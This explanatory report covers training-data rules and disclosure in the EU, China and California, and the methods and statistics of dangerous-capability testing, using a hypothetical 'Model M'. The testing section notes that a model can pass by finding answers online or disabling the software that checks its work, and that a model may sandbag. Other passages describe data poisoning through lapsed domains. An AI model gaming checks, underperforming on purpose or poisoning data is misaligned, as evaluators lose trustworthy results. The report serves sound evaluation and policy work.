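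Both texts fit the bank much better than they fit Model M. The bank can compare its records with the people who apply for loans and see whether a group, such as young applicants, is missing. Model M's developer cannot make a similar comparison, because people will use the model for programming, poetry and tax advice, and nobody can state what 50 trillion tokens should be representative of. Article 10 does not apply to Model M as a general-purpose model. It would apply to the bank if the bank built a credit-scoring system on Model M and trained it further on its own records, but the bank could hardly inspect Model M's original training data.

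### China's pass marks

China has gone furthest in setting numerical requirements. Three national standards on generative AI took effect there on November 1, 2025. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity technology—Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025), or GB/T 45652, covers the data. GB/T 45654 covers the services built with it, and the third standard covers data labelling. The "T" means they are recommended, not mandatory. But *Cybersecurity Technology*, a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, shows that GB/T 45654 is intended to support the filing and registration of AI services that can shape public opinion, so companies that need to register have good reason to follow it.

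GB/T 45652 includes permission rules similar to those in Europe. A developer may not collect data that others have clearly prohibited it from collecting, must follow the licences of open datasets, and needs a channel for copyright complaints. It must also label each sample with its origin, which for a web page is the address. Few developers would find this easy for 2 million domains, but it would let them find one publisher's pages later and remove them before the next training run.

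Content checks have three stages. The developer first assesses each source, and may not use one in which more than 5 percent of the material is illegal or harmful. It then filters all the remaining data with keywords, classifiers or human spot checks. Finally, an assessor draws random samples from the whole training set. People read at least 4,000 items, of which at least 96 percent must be free of risky content. Software scans at least 10 percent of the data, of which at least 98 percent must be free of risky content.

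In GB/T 45652, "risky" refers to 29 kinds of risk listed in GB/T 45654. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, a translation of the draft, notes that the draft's idea of safety covers physical harm and disinformation, but also criticism of Communist Party rule and unflattering portrayals of China. A dataset could therefore pass in China because someone had removed material that a European historian would want to keep.

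The arithmetic of the hand check is the same whatever the definition. With 4,000 items and a pass mark of 96 percent, at most 160 may fail. If exactly 160 do, the estimated share of risky items is 4 percent, and the 95 percent margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.96 × 0.04 / 4,000) ≈ 0.006

or about 0.6 percentage points. The true share is then probably between 3.4 and 4.6 percent. The margin depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the size of the dataset, so 4,000 items are enough to estimate a common problem even in a huge collection.

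A dataset slightly over the limit can still pass. If 4.5 percent of the items were risky, a sample would contain 180 of them on average, but about 7 percent of samples would contain 160 or fewer and pass. GB/T 45652 does not limit how many times a developer can draw a new sample after a failure, and it allows developers to assess themselves. A developer that kept resampling this dataset would have about an even chance of passing within ten attempts.

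The hand check is much worse at finding rare items. If the average item in Model M's training set is 1,000 tokens long, the set has 50 billion items, and the assessor reads one in every 12.5 million. If one item in 100,000 contained usable instructions for making a weapon, the set would have 500,000 such items, but a sample of 4,000 would have only a 4 percent chance of including one. Even if the assessor found one, the set would still pass, because weapon instructions count the same as any other risky item under the rule. A set exactly at the limit could contain up to 2 billion risky items.

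The automated check covers far more items, about 5 billion for Model M, so nearly all of its error comes from the software rather than from sampling. A classifier that fails to recognise coded language or an unfamiliar dialect will keep missing it however many items it checks. Deliberate poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents to make the model misbehave later, is even harder to detect because the documents may look harmless. GB/T 45652 recommends testing for poisoning but makes that item optional in the assessment.

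One rule is hard to apply to a web crawl. Data of the same type, such as text in one language, must come from several sources, each supplying at least 1 percent, so there can be at most 100 sources. The developer cannot comply if each of Model M's 2 million domains counts as a source, so the rule makes sense only if "source" means something like a whole crawl or a purchased collection. But that definition also weakens the 5 percent limit for each source, because a few thoroughly toxic websites would barely raise the average.

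GB/T 45654, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity technology—Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025), adds tests of what the finished service produces. Its assessment methods are in an appendix that is for reference only. According to CSET, the standard builds on a technical document from February 2024. That document asked providers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering every listed risk. An assessor would put at least 1,000 of them to the model, and at least 90 percent of the answers had to be acceptable.

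The 2024 document also set tests for whether a model refuses too little or too much. Providers kept at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer, and an assessor drew at least 300 from each group. The model had to refuse at least 95 percent of the first group and no more than 5 percent of the second. This design is sensible because a model can't pass by refusing everything. Its weakness is that providers write the questions themselves and can train the model on them.

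CSET doubts how enforceable the stricter parts of GB/T 45654 are, given fierce competition and the pace of new models in China. Still, a regulator can check whether 160 or 161 items failed, whereas there is no comparable way to check whether Model M's data is "sufficiently representative".

### Synthetic data, other models' outputs and labellers

Developers increasingly train on text written by other models, and the opt-out rules barely cover it. Suppose a company trained a model on the newspaper's articles before the newspaper opted out, and Model M's developer now uses that model to write millions of paraphrases. Model M learns from the articles indirectly, but the paraphrases have no opt-out attached. A passage in Keller and Thomson's draft would have developers pass on preferences with any model they distribute. That passage is still an open issue in the working group, and it does not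 mention the text the model writes. The Code's copyright chapter has no measure on synthetic data either.

China's data standard, GB/T 45652, goes further. It requires a developer that fine-tunes on AI-generated content to record which service produced it, the version and the date, and to have a way to catch false statements before training the new model on them. It also recommends checking data distilled from other models against human values. These steps don't show whether the company behind the other model allowed the use. Many AI companies forbid customers to train competing models on their outputs. GB/T 45652 does not mention such bans, though the general rule against collecting data that others have put off limits might cover them.

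The people who label data and rate answers get the least attention. Many read violent or sexual material for hours so that a model will learn to avoid it. ISO/IEC 5259 treats labelling as a source of error in the data, and the Code's copyright chapter protects photographers whose pictures are used for training but not the workers paid to describe those pictures. In China, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity technology—Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (2025) has a chapter on labelling staff, with headings on security training, task assignment and personnel management. The February 2024 document called for providers to give labellers enough time for each task. That would make the work more bearable, but the document was a standard for the safety of AI services, and the extra time was meant to prevent mistakes.

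## Disclosing what a model was trained on

A newspaper that has opted out of AI training can check its server logs for continued crawler visits, but it cannot tell from them whether anyone trained a model on its articles. It has to rely on the developer to disclose that. Since August 2, 2025, the AI Act has required every provider that puts a new general-purpose model on the EU market to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form, which, unlike the Code of Practice, is compulsory, even for open-source models.

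### The EU template

The form begins with the names of the provider and the model, the date the model reached the EU market, and any earlier general-purpose model that the provider modified to make it. The provider then ticks a size band for each kind of data. For text, the bands are less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. Model M's developer, which used 50 trillion tokens, would tick the same band as a developer that used 11 trillion. The provider also describes the types of content and the languages, and gives the month it last collected data.

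The provider must name and link to every "large" public dataset, meaning one that makes up more than 3 percent of all the public data of its kind used in training. If 20 trillion of Model M's tokens came from public datasets, the provider would have to name any dataset of more than 600 billion tokens. A dataset of 500 billion tokens, enough for about 5 million books, would need only a general description. The Commission forbids splitting a dataset to get below the limit.

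For data licensed from rights holders, the provider only has to disclose that it has such licences and whether they cover text, images, audio or video. The Commission reasons that the rights holders already know about the agreements because they signed them, although a journalist whose publisher licensed its archive may not know. The provider must name other private datasets only if their use is publicly known, and otherwise describes them in general terms.

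The field on scraped data is the most demanding. It covers data collected by the provider's own crawlers or by others working on its behalf. The provider gives the crawlers' names and purposes, how they treat paywalls and robots.txt, the period of collection, the kinds of websites crawled, and a list of the most important domains. Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages, belongs under public datasets instead.

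In the field for user data, the provider must disclose whether it trained on people's conversations with the model or on data from its other products, such as email or social media, and name those products. In the field for synthetic data, it must name any general-purpose models on the market whose outputs it used. It must also describe any unreleased models it used this way, including their training data if omitting it would let the provider avoid the other fields. If Model M was trained on another model's paraphrases of a newspaper's articles, the newspaper could at least find out which model wrote them. Another field covers all other data, such as scanned books and answers written by paid labellers.

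The last section of the form covers data processing. In it, the provider lists the opt-out formats it respected and describes in general terms how it removed illegal content, for example with keywords or classifiers.

A provider that trains its model further must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the new data materially changes the summary's content. Providers of models that reached the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply. If they can't recover some of the information without disproportionate effort, they must identify and justify the gap. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Model M's developer, 3 percent is $60 million. But the office checks only whether the provider filled in the form properly,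 and has ruled out investigating whether particular works were in the training data.

### What a newspaper could learn from 200,000 names

To complete the domain field, Model M's developer ranks the 2 million domains by how much content it took from each and lists the top 10 percent, or 200,000 names. A small or medium-sized company lists the top 5 percent or 1,000 names, whichever is fewer. MLex's *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reported uncertainty about the requirement's scope. The Commission's wording, the top 10 percent "of all domain names", fits a count of names better than another possible reading, which covers only the largest domains that together supply 10 percent of the content. Under that reading, the list might contain only a few dozen domains.

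The 200,000 figure also assumes that the developer's own crawlers visited all 2 million domains. If the developer got the content of 1.5 million of them only through Common Crawl, the list would shrink to 50,000.

A newspaper that finds its domain on the list learns that the developer scraped its site and trained on at least some of the content. With the crawler's name and the collection period, the newspaper can search its logs for visits and check whether any came after its opt-out. That might justify a letter from a lawyer. The list doesn't show how many articles the developer used, which ones, or whether the developer filtered out pages fetched after the opt-out.

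If the newspaper is missing from the list, it learns almost nothing. It could be among the 1.8 million unlisted domains, its articles could have come through Common Crawl, or someone could have copied them to another site. Because the list ranks sites by size, a photographer with a small portfolio page will probably never appear. The list also gives only main domains such as example.com, so a blog on a shared platform may appear only under the platform's name.

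The Commission recommends that providers tell rights holders, on request, whether they scraped and used material from a domain that is not on the list, although no provider has to do so.

### California's AB 2013

California's training data law, AB 2013, took effect on January 1, 2026. Developers must post a "high-level summary" of their datasets on their websites, covering 12 listed items, for any generative AI system released since January 2022, according to Goodwin (2026). The law has no compute or revenue threshold. It overlaps with the EU form but differs on several points:

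| Subject | EU template | AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Names of large public datasets and of the top 10 percent of scraped domains | Sources or owners of the datasets, with no domain list |
| Amount | A size band for each kind of data | Number of data points, which may be a general range |
| Copyright | Measures taken to respect opt-outs | Whether the data includes anything under copyright, trademark or patent |
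| Personal data | Whether the provider trained on its users' data | Whether the data includes personal or aggregate consumer information |
| Purpose | No field | How the datasets serve the system's intended purpose |
| Processing | Removal of illegal content | Any cleaning or modification, and the reason for it |
| Dates | Period of crawling and latest collection | Period of collection, whether it continues, and when the developer first used the data |
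| Synthetic data | Names of the models that produced it | Whether the developer used it |

Nearly every developer that trains on the web has to answer yes to California's copyright question, so the answer doesn't tell authors whether their own work was used. The EU form's lists of names are more useful for that. A model released in 2023 already needs a summary in California, while its developer has until August 2027 to provide one in the EU. California's law, AB 2013, sets no penalty of its own. In *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, Sokhansanj (2026) called the law "modest on its face" and noted in January that the state had not yet enforced it.

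xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, sued to block the law on December 29, 2025. It argued that its datasets are trade secrets, "valuable precisely because they are not public", as Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quoted from the complaint. In xAI's view, forced disclosure takes its property in violation of the Fifth Amendment and compels it to speak in violation of the First. The company also told the court that the law gives competitors a "roadmap" to its methods, according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*. The same report cites the lawmaker Jacqui Irwin's purpose for the bill, which was to help consumers compare AI products.

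On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law during the case because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win. *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) quotes his objection to xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. xAI appealed. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that on November 18 xAI asked the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, to reverse the ruling, and that the court had not published a decision by November 28. The law applies in the meantime. Even a win on appeal would only suspend it for xAI until the courts settle the constitutional questions.

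While challenging California's AB 2013, xAI published an EU summary of the training data for Grok 4.5. Maynard (2026) used that summary to show how little the EU's size bands reveal. xAI can argue that the summary disclosed nothing valuable. But AB 2013 also accepts general ranges, so xAI still has to explain why a high-level summary under that law would reveal more.

### Keeping a record for each dataset

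A developer can fill in either form accurately only if it has kept track of its data. The Data Provenance Standards are a voluntary way to do that. The Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies including IBM and Mastercard, released the first full version in 2024. The supplier of a dataset attaches a record in a common format that software can read. The record identifies the dataset, its issuer, its origin, when and how it was produced, and any older datasets it draws on. It also covers use, including the licence, evidence of consent, privacy protections, and limits on where a buyer may store or process the data.

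If Model M's developer bought 40 collections with such records, its staff could complete much of the EU form without contacting each supplier. The standards are less helpful for a web crawl, because each record describes one dataset and a single licence entry can't express the terms of 2 million websites. The records are also only as reliable as the suppliers who write them, and the standards don't require anyone to publish them.

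### What developers have published

For the first few months, the largest developers did not publish summaries in the EU's format. OpenAI and Google released new models in the second half of 2025 with only very brief descriptions of their training data (Open Future, *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, 2025).

In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) describe looking for summaries in January 2026 through search engines, chatbots, model repositories and companies' legal pages. They found four, from Hugging Face, the Swiss AI Initiative, the Polish project SpeakLeash and the image company Bria AI, and none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They also graded a Microsoft file on its Phi-4 model that resembled the EU form.

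The method has 242 checks, such as whether a contact address is present or a description is clear. An evaluator scores each check 1, 0.5 or 0, and a second person verifies the results. More important checks count for more. The checks produce one score for transparency (whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct) and another for usefulness (whether people can find and understand it). The Swiss model, Apertus, scored 93 percent for transparency and 97 percent for usefulness. Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 33 and 25 percent. When answering whether it had trained on public data, Microsoft wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

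The scores depend on the weights the researchers chose. They also exclude fields that do not apply, which is fair but lets a developer score well while disclosing little. Bria AI, which reported using only licensed data, had few fields to complete and scored 87 and 95 percent.

Enforcement quickly changed these numbers. Blankvoort and Pandit's group, the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, has kept counting the summaries. On August 7, five days after enforcement began, the lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported 39 summaries, most graded C for transparency and C or D for usefulness. The lab's later running tally, *GPAI Training Transparency*, lists 80 summaries, 64 of them graded, and 46 models that seem to need a summary but have none. Small open projects, many of them European, have the best grades. Every OpenAI or Anthropic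 summary the lab has graded got a D+ for usefulness.

The count of missing summaries is less certain than the grades. The lab calls the count preliminary, and one summary can legitimately cover several versions of a model. There is also no central register, as Maynard noted, so a summary that seems to be missing may be on an obscure help page. The lab found OpenAI's summary on a general page about the AI Act, separate from its model documentation.

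The training data summary for Apertus 1.5 is a good example. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) gives the exact amount of text, 17 trillion tokens, and names 18 large datasets with licences and links. One entry describes a "multilingual web text corpus derived from filtered Common Crawl data" and notes that the developers removed personal information and pages covered by robots.txt opt-outs. They checked which sites had opted out by January 2025 and deleted those sites' pages from crawls going back to 2013. But the summary has a large gap in its scraping section, where the developers ticked "yes" to using crawlers and gave no details. The AI Accountability Lab's *Apertus v1.5* (2026) therefore scored that section at about 2 percent for transparency.

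OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) gives much less detail. It names only one dataset, Common Crawl, and doesn't specify the version. It identifies OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, but the collection period is long, from about 2018 to December 2025. Where the form calls for a list of domains, OpenAI instead described types of source, namely technical repositories, government resources, "community and general-interest sites, and region-specific portals". A newspaper could not tell from this description whether its site was included.

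As of August 7, the AI Accountability Lab had found no provider, OpenAI included, that named the websites it crawled. NVIDIA's summary for its Nemotron 3 and 3.5 models, dated August 10, listed dozens of models used to write synthetic data and more than 20 public datasets, but only two domains, github.com and youtube.com. Unless NVIDIA crawled very few sites, those two can hardly be a tenth of them.

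The lab also objected to wording such as Microsoft's "may use", which leaves readers unsure whether the company filtered anything. According to the lab's tally, the AI Office is investigating how well providers comply. The office's decision about what to accept in the domain field will matter more than any other it makes about the form, because that field contains most of the information an individual website owner can use.

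### Trade secrets, security and cost

Many rights holders want a list of every work, because a copyright owner sues over particular works and needs to know which ones a developer copied. Civil society groups have asked for less. Open Future's blueprint (2024) proposed disclosing exact sizes and a list of every dataset. The Commission adopted its categories but replaced the exact figures with ranges, which Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* called watering down.

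The trade secret objection is strongest against disclosing exact sizes, which the EU form does not require. Developers spend heavily to find out how much code, mathematics and ordinary prose to mix, and a rival could copy the proportions. The objection is weaker for the names of public datasets, since competitors already assume that everyone uses Common Crawl. A domain list falls in between. Most of Model M's 200,000 domain names would not surprise competitors, but a few might reveal an unusually good source of, say, medical discussions.

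Disclosure also raises a security concern, because an attacker who knows which sites a developer crawls could buy one whose registration has lapsed and use it to poison the next model's training data. The danger is greatest for small, neglected sites, and a list of the largest 10 percent of sites leaves most of those out.

The effort disclosure takes depends on the level of detail. A developer that stores web addresses with its data can count content by domain with a routine query. Identifying individual works is much harder. California's AB 412, a bill still before the legislature in June, would require developers to identify the registered copyrighted works they train on. In a Techdirt article, Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called compliance practically impossible. The US Copyright Office has no machine-readable list of works for developers to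 compare their data with, and some owners register software without making the code public.

That is a good argument against matching works to owners, but not against keeping addresses. At 100 bytes per address, a full list for Model M's 50 billion items would take up 5 terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive. A search engine could make good use of such a file, though few newspapers could.

Disclosure also helps people sue. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments, and the AI Accountability Lab found nothing about scraped domains in Anthropic's summary. The EU form exists partly to help rights holders enforce their rights, so wanting to avoid lawsuits, though understandable, isn't a valid reason to leave the field for scraped domains empty.

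Researchers need to know whether the questions from a test were in the training data, because if they were, a high score may reflect memory instead of ability. To check, they look for long runs of identical words in the test and the data. Anyone can try this with Apertus, because its developers publish the data or the means to rebuild it. The summary for NVIDIA's Nemotron models lists a private dataset called "Scale HLE". Scale AI helped to create Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a well-known test, but readers cannot tell from the name alone whether the dataset contains questions from the test or new ones in the same style.

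Some researchers doubt that longer lists would help much. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) argues that existing laws don't reveal the practices and reasoning behind a dataset, which matter as well as its contents. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares training data summaries to nutrition labels and criticises policymakers for paying too little attention to research on which disclosures work. For the newspaper, a disclosure works if it leads to an answer about the newspaper's own articles.

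### Options between a summary and a full list

Developers could give the details to a regulator in confidence. The EU already requires this in part, since providers must keep technical documentation on the origin and selection of their data and give it to the AI Office on request. A regulator could hold Model M's full domain list without showing it to competitors, which would remove much of the trade secret objection. But the newspaper would gain nothing unless the regulator also answered its questions. The AI Office does not check individual works, and it would need more staff to take on that task.

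A search tool would serve the newspaper better. The newspaper could enter its domain and get the addresses and dates of the pages used in training. If the tool also searched the text of the training data, the newspaper could find copies of its articles on other sites, which a list of domains would not reveal. Text search is technically possible at large scale. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research organisation, lets the public trace its OLMo models' answers to matching passages in trillions of tokens of training data.

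A competitor could try to reconstruct the domain list by searching for one site after another. The developer could prevent this by making users prove that they control a site before searching for it. They could do so by, for example, placing a code on the site, as search engines require for their webmaster tools. The developer would also need to limit the number of text searches. The tool would still miss paraphrases, including those written by other models.

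Researchers could use the same index to look for leaked test questions without sending the secret questions to the developer. They could convert each run of words into a hash, a short code that is easy to compute from the text but very hard to reverse, and send only the hashes. The developer would hash its own data the same way and report the matches. It would learn which questions were already in its data but almost nothing about the others.

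A search tool is only as reliable as its index, so someone has to audit the index. An auditor could draw 3,000 random items from Model M's stored training data and check that each appears in the index with the correct origin and opt-out status. If all 3,000 were right, the auditor could be 95 percent confident that the error rate was below about 0.1 percent. In a set of 50 billion items, that would still allow nearly 50 million errors. The sample would therefore be good evidence that the developer's system works, but it would provide little evidence about whether any single article was indexed correctly.

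The auditor also has to check that the developer has handed over all the data, and can do this roughly with the training compute formula. Dividing Model M's 1.2 × 10^26 operations by 6 times its 400 billion parameters gives 50 trillion tokens. If the records accounted for only 30 trillion, the developer would have to show that it had trained on some data more than once, or explain where the other 20 trillion came from.

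## Testing a model: methods, drafts and sources of error

A developer has to test Model M to find out whether it could help someone break into a hospital's computers, because even a complete record of its 50 trillion training tokens would not show this. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what people can make it do. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests for abilities that would help people cause serious harm.

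Suppose the developer wants to know whether criminals could use Model M to attack company networks. Its staff define the risk, choose tasks, give the model tools, try to get its best performance, score the results and compare the score with a threshold. Four texts cover parts of this process, but the finished ones leave the developer to set the threshold.

### The four texts and their stages

Only the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), final since July 2025, commits any developer to a way of testing. Companies that signed its safety and security chapter promised to follow Appendix 3, on model evaluations, for their models with systemic risk.

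NIST AI 800-2 is a voluntary guide to automated benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that software gives to a model and then scores. NIST presented the initial public draft in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* on January 30, 2026, and invited comments until March 31. Other governments' institutes were still citing that draft in July.

Those institutes belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are the European Union and nine countries, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Kenya. The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In July 2026 it completed its first best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, which builds on the NIST draft. The document is voluntary guidance for outside evaluators who run existing tests.

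The fourth text is part of ISO/IEC 42119, a series on testing AI. ISO (2025) has published Part 2, an overview that applies an older series of software-testing standards to AI systems. Part 8 will cover generative AI that takes text and produces text, including red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. The Serbian standards institute listed Part 8 as a proposal in June 2025, and DIN's *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-8*, a German listing, dates the project's start to that September, although Singapore proposed it as a world first in April 2026, according to W.Media's *Singapore proposes new AI testing standard* (2026).

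ISO lists Part 8 as an approved work item for which a working group has prepared a draft, but developers cannot follow it yet. It will be a Technical Specification, which ISO uses when a subject is still developing.

### From a risk to a set of tasks

Signatories of the Code must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of populations or powerful people. They write scenarios for each risk, according to *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's copy of the text. The number and detail of the scenarios only have to be "appropriate".

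In one scenario for Model M, five criminals with ordinary programming skills and $5,000 try to get into a mid-sized company's network and copy its customer records. Details like these determine how hard the testers have to try. A test designed around this group might miss what a state intelligence service could do with the same model.

The Network's document advises evaluators to write down why they are testing, exactly which ability they want to measure, and what they are leaving out. France's evaluation institute, INESIA, also recommends deciding first which results would change the next step, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). If no score could lead Model M's developer to delay or restrict the release, the test has little point.

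The developer then chooses 200 exercises in which the model has to find and exploit a weakness in a practice computer system. NAAIMES advises testers to read individual tasks and check that the set is neither too easy nor too hard. If all the best models score 98 percent, the benchmark is saturated and can no longer distinguish between them. Testers also need a comparison, because a score of 60 percent is hard to interpret until they know, for example, that a professional with a day per exercise solves 40 percent.

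Even good exercises cover only part of the scenario. The criminals also have to choose a victim, avoid detection and turn the stolen data into money. A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is supposed to measure, and external validity if its results match real-world outcomes. Appendix 3 requires external validity but does not explain how to show it.

One way to improve testing is to combine several kinds of test. The Code's examples include question sets, red teaming and human uplift studies. Signatories must also do open-ended testing for behaviour that nobody thought to put in a benchmark. The Network's document covers only automated tests, and leaves out red teaming, uplift studies and most of what is specific to testing agents (models that use tools and carry out many steps on their own). NIST has begun to fill the gap on uplift studies with a draft, which it announced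 in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where "SI" stands for super intelligence.

### Tools, effort and scoring

A language model on its own only produces text. To attempt the exercises, Model M needs a scaffold, which is software that passes its commands to a computer and returns the results. It also needs a sandbox, an isolated environment where those commands can't affect anything outside it. Under Appendix 3, the tools used in testing must at least match those the developer expects customers to use. If the company plans to sell Model M as a coding agent, for example, it can't rely on tests of the model as a plain chatbot to show that it is harmless.

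Many smaller settings also change the score. NAAIMES tells evaluators to record how long the model may reason, how much randomness goes into its answers, and which company's computers run it. The same model can have different abilities at two providers, because one has compressed the parameters to save money or limits how much text the model can read at once. Testers can catch some of these problems by first checking that a few results roughly agree with published scores.

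They also have to decide how to handle safeguards. If Model M refuses 30 of the 200 exercises, its safety training works on those requests, but the model may still be able to do them, and a criminal may find a way around the refusals. Appendix 3 therefore provides for giving testers, where appropriate, the version with the fewest safeguards.

Elicitation is testers' effort to draw out a model's full ability, for example with better instructions, more attempts or extra training. Signatories must use methods that are at least "state-of-the-art". They must match the elicitation that misuse actors in the scenario could manage, and reduce the chance that the model deliberately performs badly (sandbagging). Under the Code, at least 20 business days for testing is appropriate for most risks and methods. Testers also need enough computing power for long and repeated runs, and enough engineering support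 to find bugs that lower the score.

Elicitation can also inflate a score. If the testers try 50 sets of instructions on the same 200 exercises and report the best result, some of the improvement will be luck. NAAIMES calls tuning and scoring on the same tasks one of the most common and consequential mistakes, and recommends dividing the tasks into three separate groups. Model M's testers could use 5 exercises to get to know the model, 145 to improve their instructions and settings, and the last 50, which they shouldn't look at beforehand, only for the final score. The usual split is 70 to 80 percent of tasks for tuning and 20 to 30 percent for the final test, which the document presents as a rule of thumb.

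Scoring is easy when a program can check whether the model retrieved a hidden file. For a written attack plan, testers often use another language model as the judge, with a detailed marking scheme. NAAIMES advises checking a sample of the judge's marks against human ones. Testers should also read transcripts, because a model can pass without doing the task, for example by finding the answers online or disabling the software that checks its work. Transcripts can also reveal correct solutions that failed because of their formatting.

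### How much a score can show

Suppose Model M solves 120 of 200 exercises, or 60 percent. If the exercises are a random sample of all the similar ones that testers could have chosen, the 95 percent margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200) ≈ 0.068

or about 7 percentage points. The model's true success rate on exercises of this kind is probably between 53 and 67 percent.

Now suppose another laboratory tests a competitor's model on 200 exercises of its own and gets 66 percent. The gap of 6 points has its own margin, which is larger because both scores are uncertain:

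1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200 + 0.66 × 0.34 / 200) ≈ 0.094

The 6-point gap is well within 9 points. Two equally capable models would differ by at least 6 points by chance about one time in five. Each laboratory would need about 1,000 exercises to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real 6-point gap. If both used the same exercises, they could compare the models exercise by exercise and would usually need fewer, because neither model would have an easier set.

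Because the three-way split leaves only 50 exercises for the final score, the margin at 60 percent grows from 7 points to almost 14. Running each exercise ten times helps less than it might seem, because it reduces the effect of chance on the model's answers but not on the testers' choice of exercises. The Network's document recommends a power analysis, which calculates how many tasks a test needs to detect a difference that matters. In AI 800-3, published in February 2026, NIST applied more elaborate statistical models to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks, and found that these statistical models often measured the uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

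Repeated attempts raise another problem. If Model M has a 5 percent chance of breaking into a system each time it tries, its chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64

or 64 percent. A developer could truthfully report either 5 percent or 64 percent for the same model. The larger figure describes an attacker who can try again cheaply and knows at once when an attempt has worked. The smaller one describes an attacker who gets caught after one failure.

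The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. If the 5 percent is instead an average over 200 exercises, and the model always solves 10 of them and never solves the other 190, its score will still be 5 percent after 20 attempts at each. Readers need the results for each exercise to tell these cases apart.

Rare failures are even harder to measure. To test a safeguard, the testers send Model M 300 harmful requests, and it refuses every one. Its true failure rate could still be almost 1 percent, since a model that fails 1 percent of the time has about a 5 percent chance of refusing all 300 (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). At that rate, a million such requests would produce about 10,000 harmful answers. To show with the same confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, the testers would need about 30,000 refusals in a row. These estimates hold only if the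 test requests resemble the ones attackers will send, and attackers look for requests that testers didn't think of.

### Judging the score against a threshold

The Code's signatories define risk tiers for each of the four main risks. The tiers must be measurable, be based at least partly on what the model can do, and include at least one that the model has not reached. Model M's developer could set the threshold for its next cyberattack tier at solving 70 percent of the exercises without help. It would also outline in advance which protections a model in that tier needs.

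Signatories must add a safety margin for uncertainty in the test, weak elicitation and changes after the test. If Model M scores 66 percent, the uncertainty range is about 59 to 73 percent, so the developer can't rule out that the model has reached the tier's threshold of 70 percent. To keep the whole range below 70, the developer would have to treat any score above about 63 percent as reaching the tier. If the developer also believed that better tools might add 10 points, that limit would fall to about 53 percent.

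The developer may continue with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. It also chooses the tiers, the exercises and the size of the margin, and must justify these choices to the AI Office. The other texts offer little help with these choices. The Network's document doesn't cover the interpretation of results. The NIST draft has a section on analysing and reporting results, but good reporting isn't enough to determine how much ability is too much.

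Small tests can work in a developer's favour because a less precise benchmark makes it easier to find no difference between models. Under the Code, a signatory can skip testing by outside evaluators if, among other conditions, its model scores no higher than a model already judged safe, within a "negligible" margin of error. If the older model scored 60 percent and Model M scored 63 percent on 200 exercises, the results would be compatible with both no change and a real gain of 12 points. Appendix 2 partly guards against this by requiring a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement error. A regulator should still ask for evidence that any gain is small, rather than accept a failure to detect one.

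### What the joint tests found

In November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first joint testing exercise for the Network, then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. They tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, on general academic knowledge, several languages, and whether it made things up when answering from a given text. The Network wanted to learn about testing methods rather than produce new findings about safety. Its members concluded that small differences in method, and in how far testers optimised the model's performance, could affect the results.

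For example, if one laboratory's scoring program rejects 12 of Model M's correct solutions because they end with an extra line of text, the model's score drops from 66 to 60 percent. This drop accounts for the whole gap between the two laboratories in the earlier example, and neither margin of error includes it.

In a second exercise, in February 2025, Singapore led tests of two open models in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. The institutes used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts on subjects such as privacy and violent crime, and had both people and a language model judge the answers. Both the strength of the safeguards and the reliability of the automated judge varied between languages. A developer that relied on the automated judge alone could therefore mistake a judging error for a safety problem, or miss a real one.

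The third exercise, in July 2025, covered agents. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the part on cybersecurity. Again, the members were mainly interested in how to run such tests.

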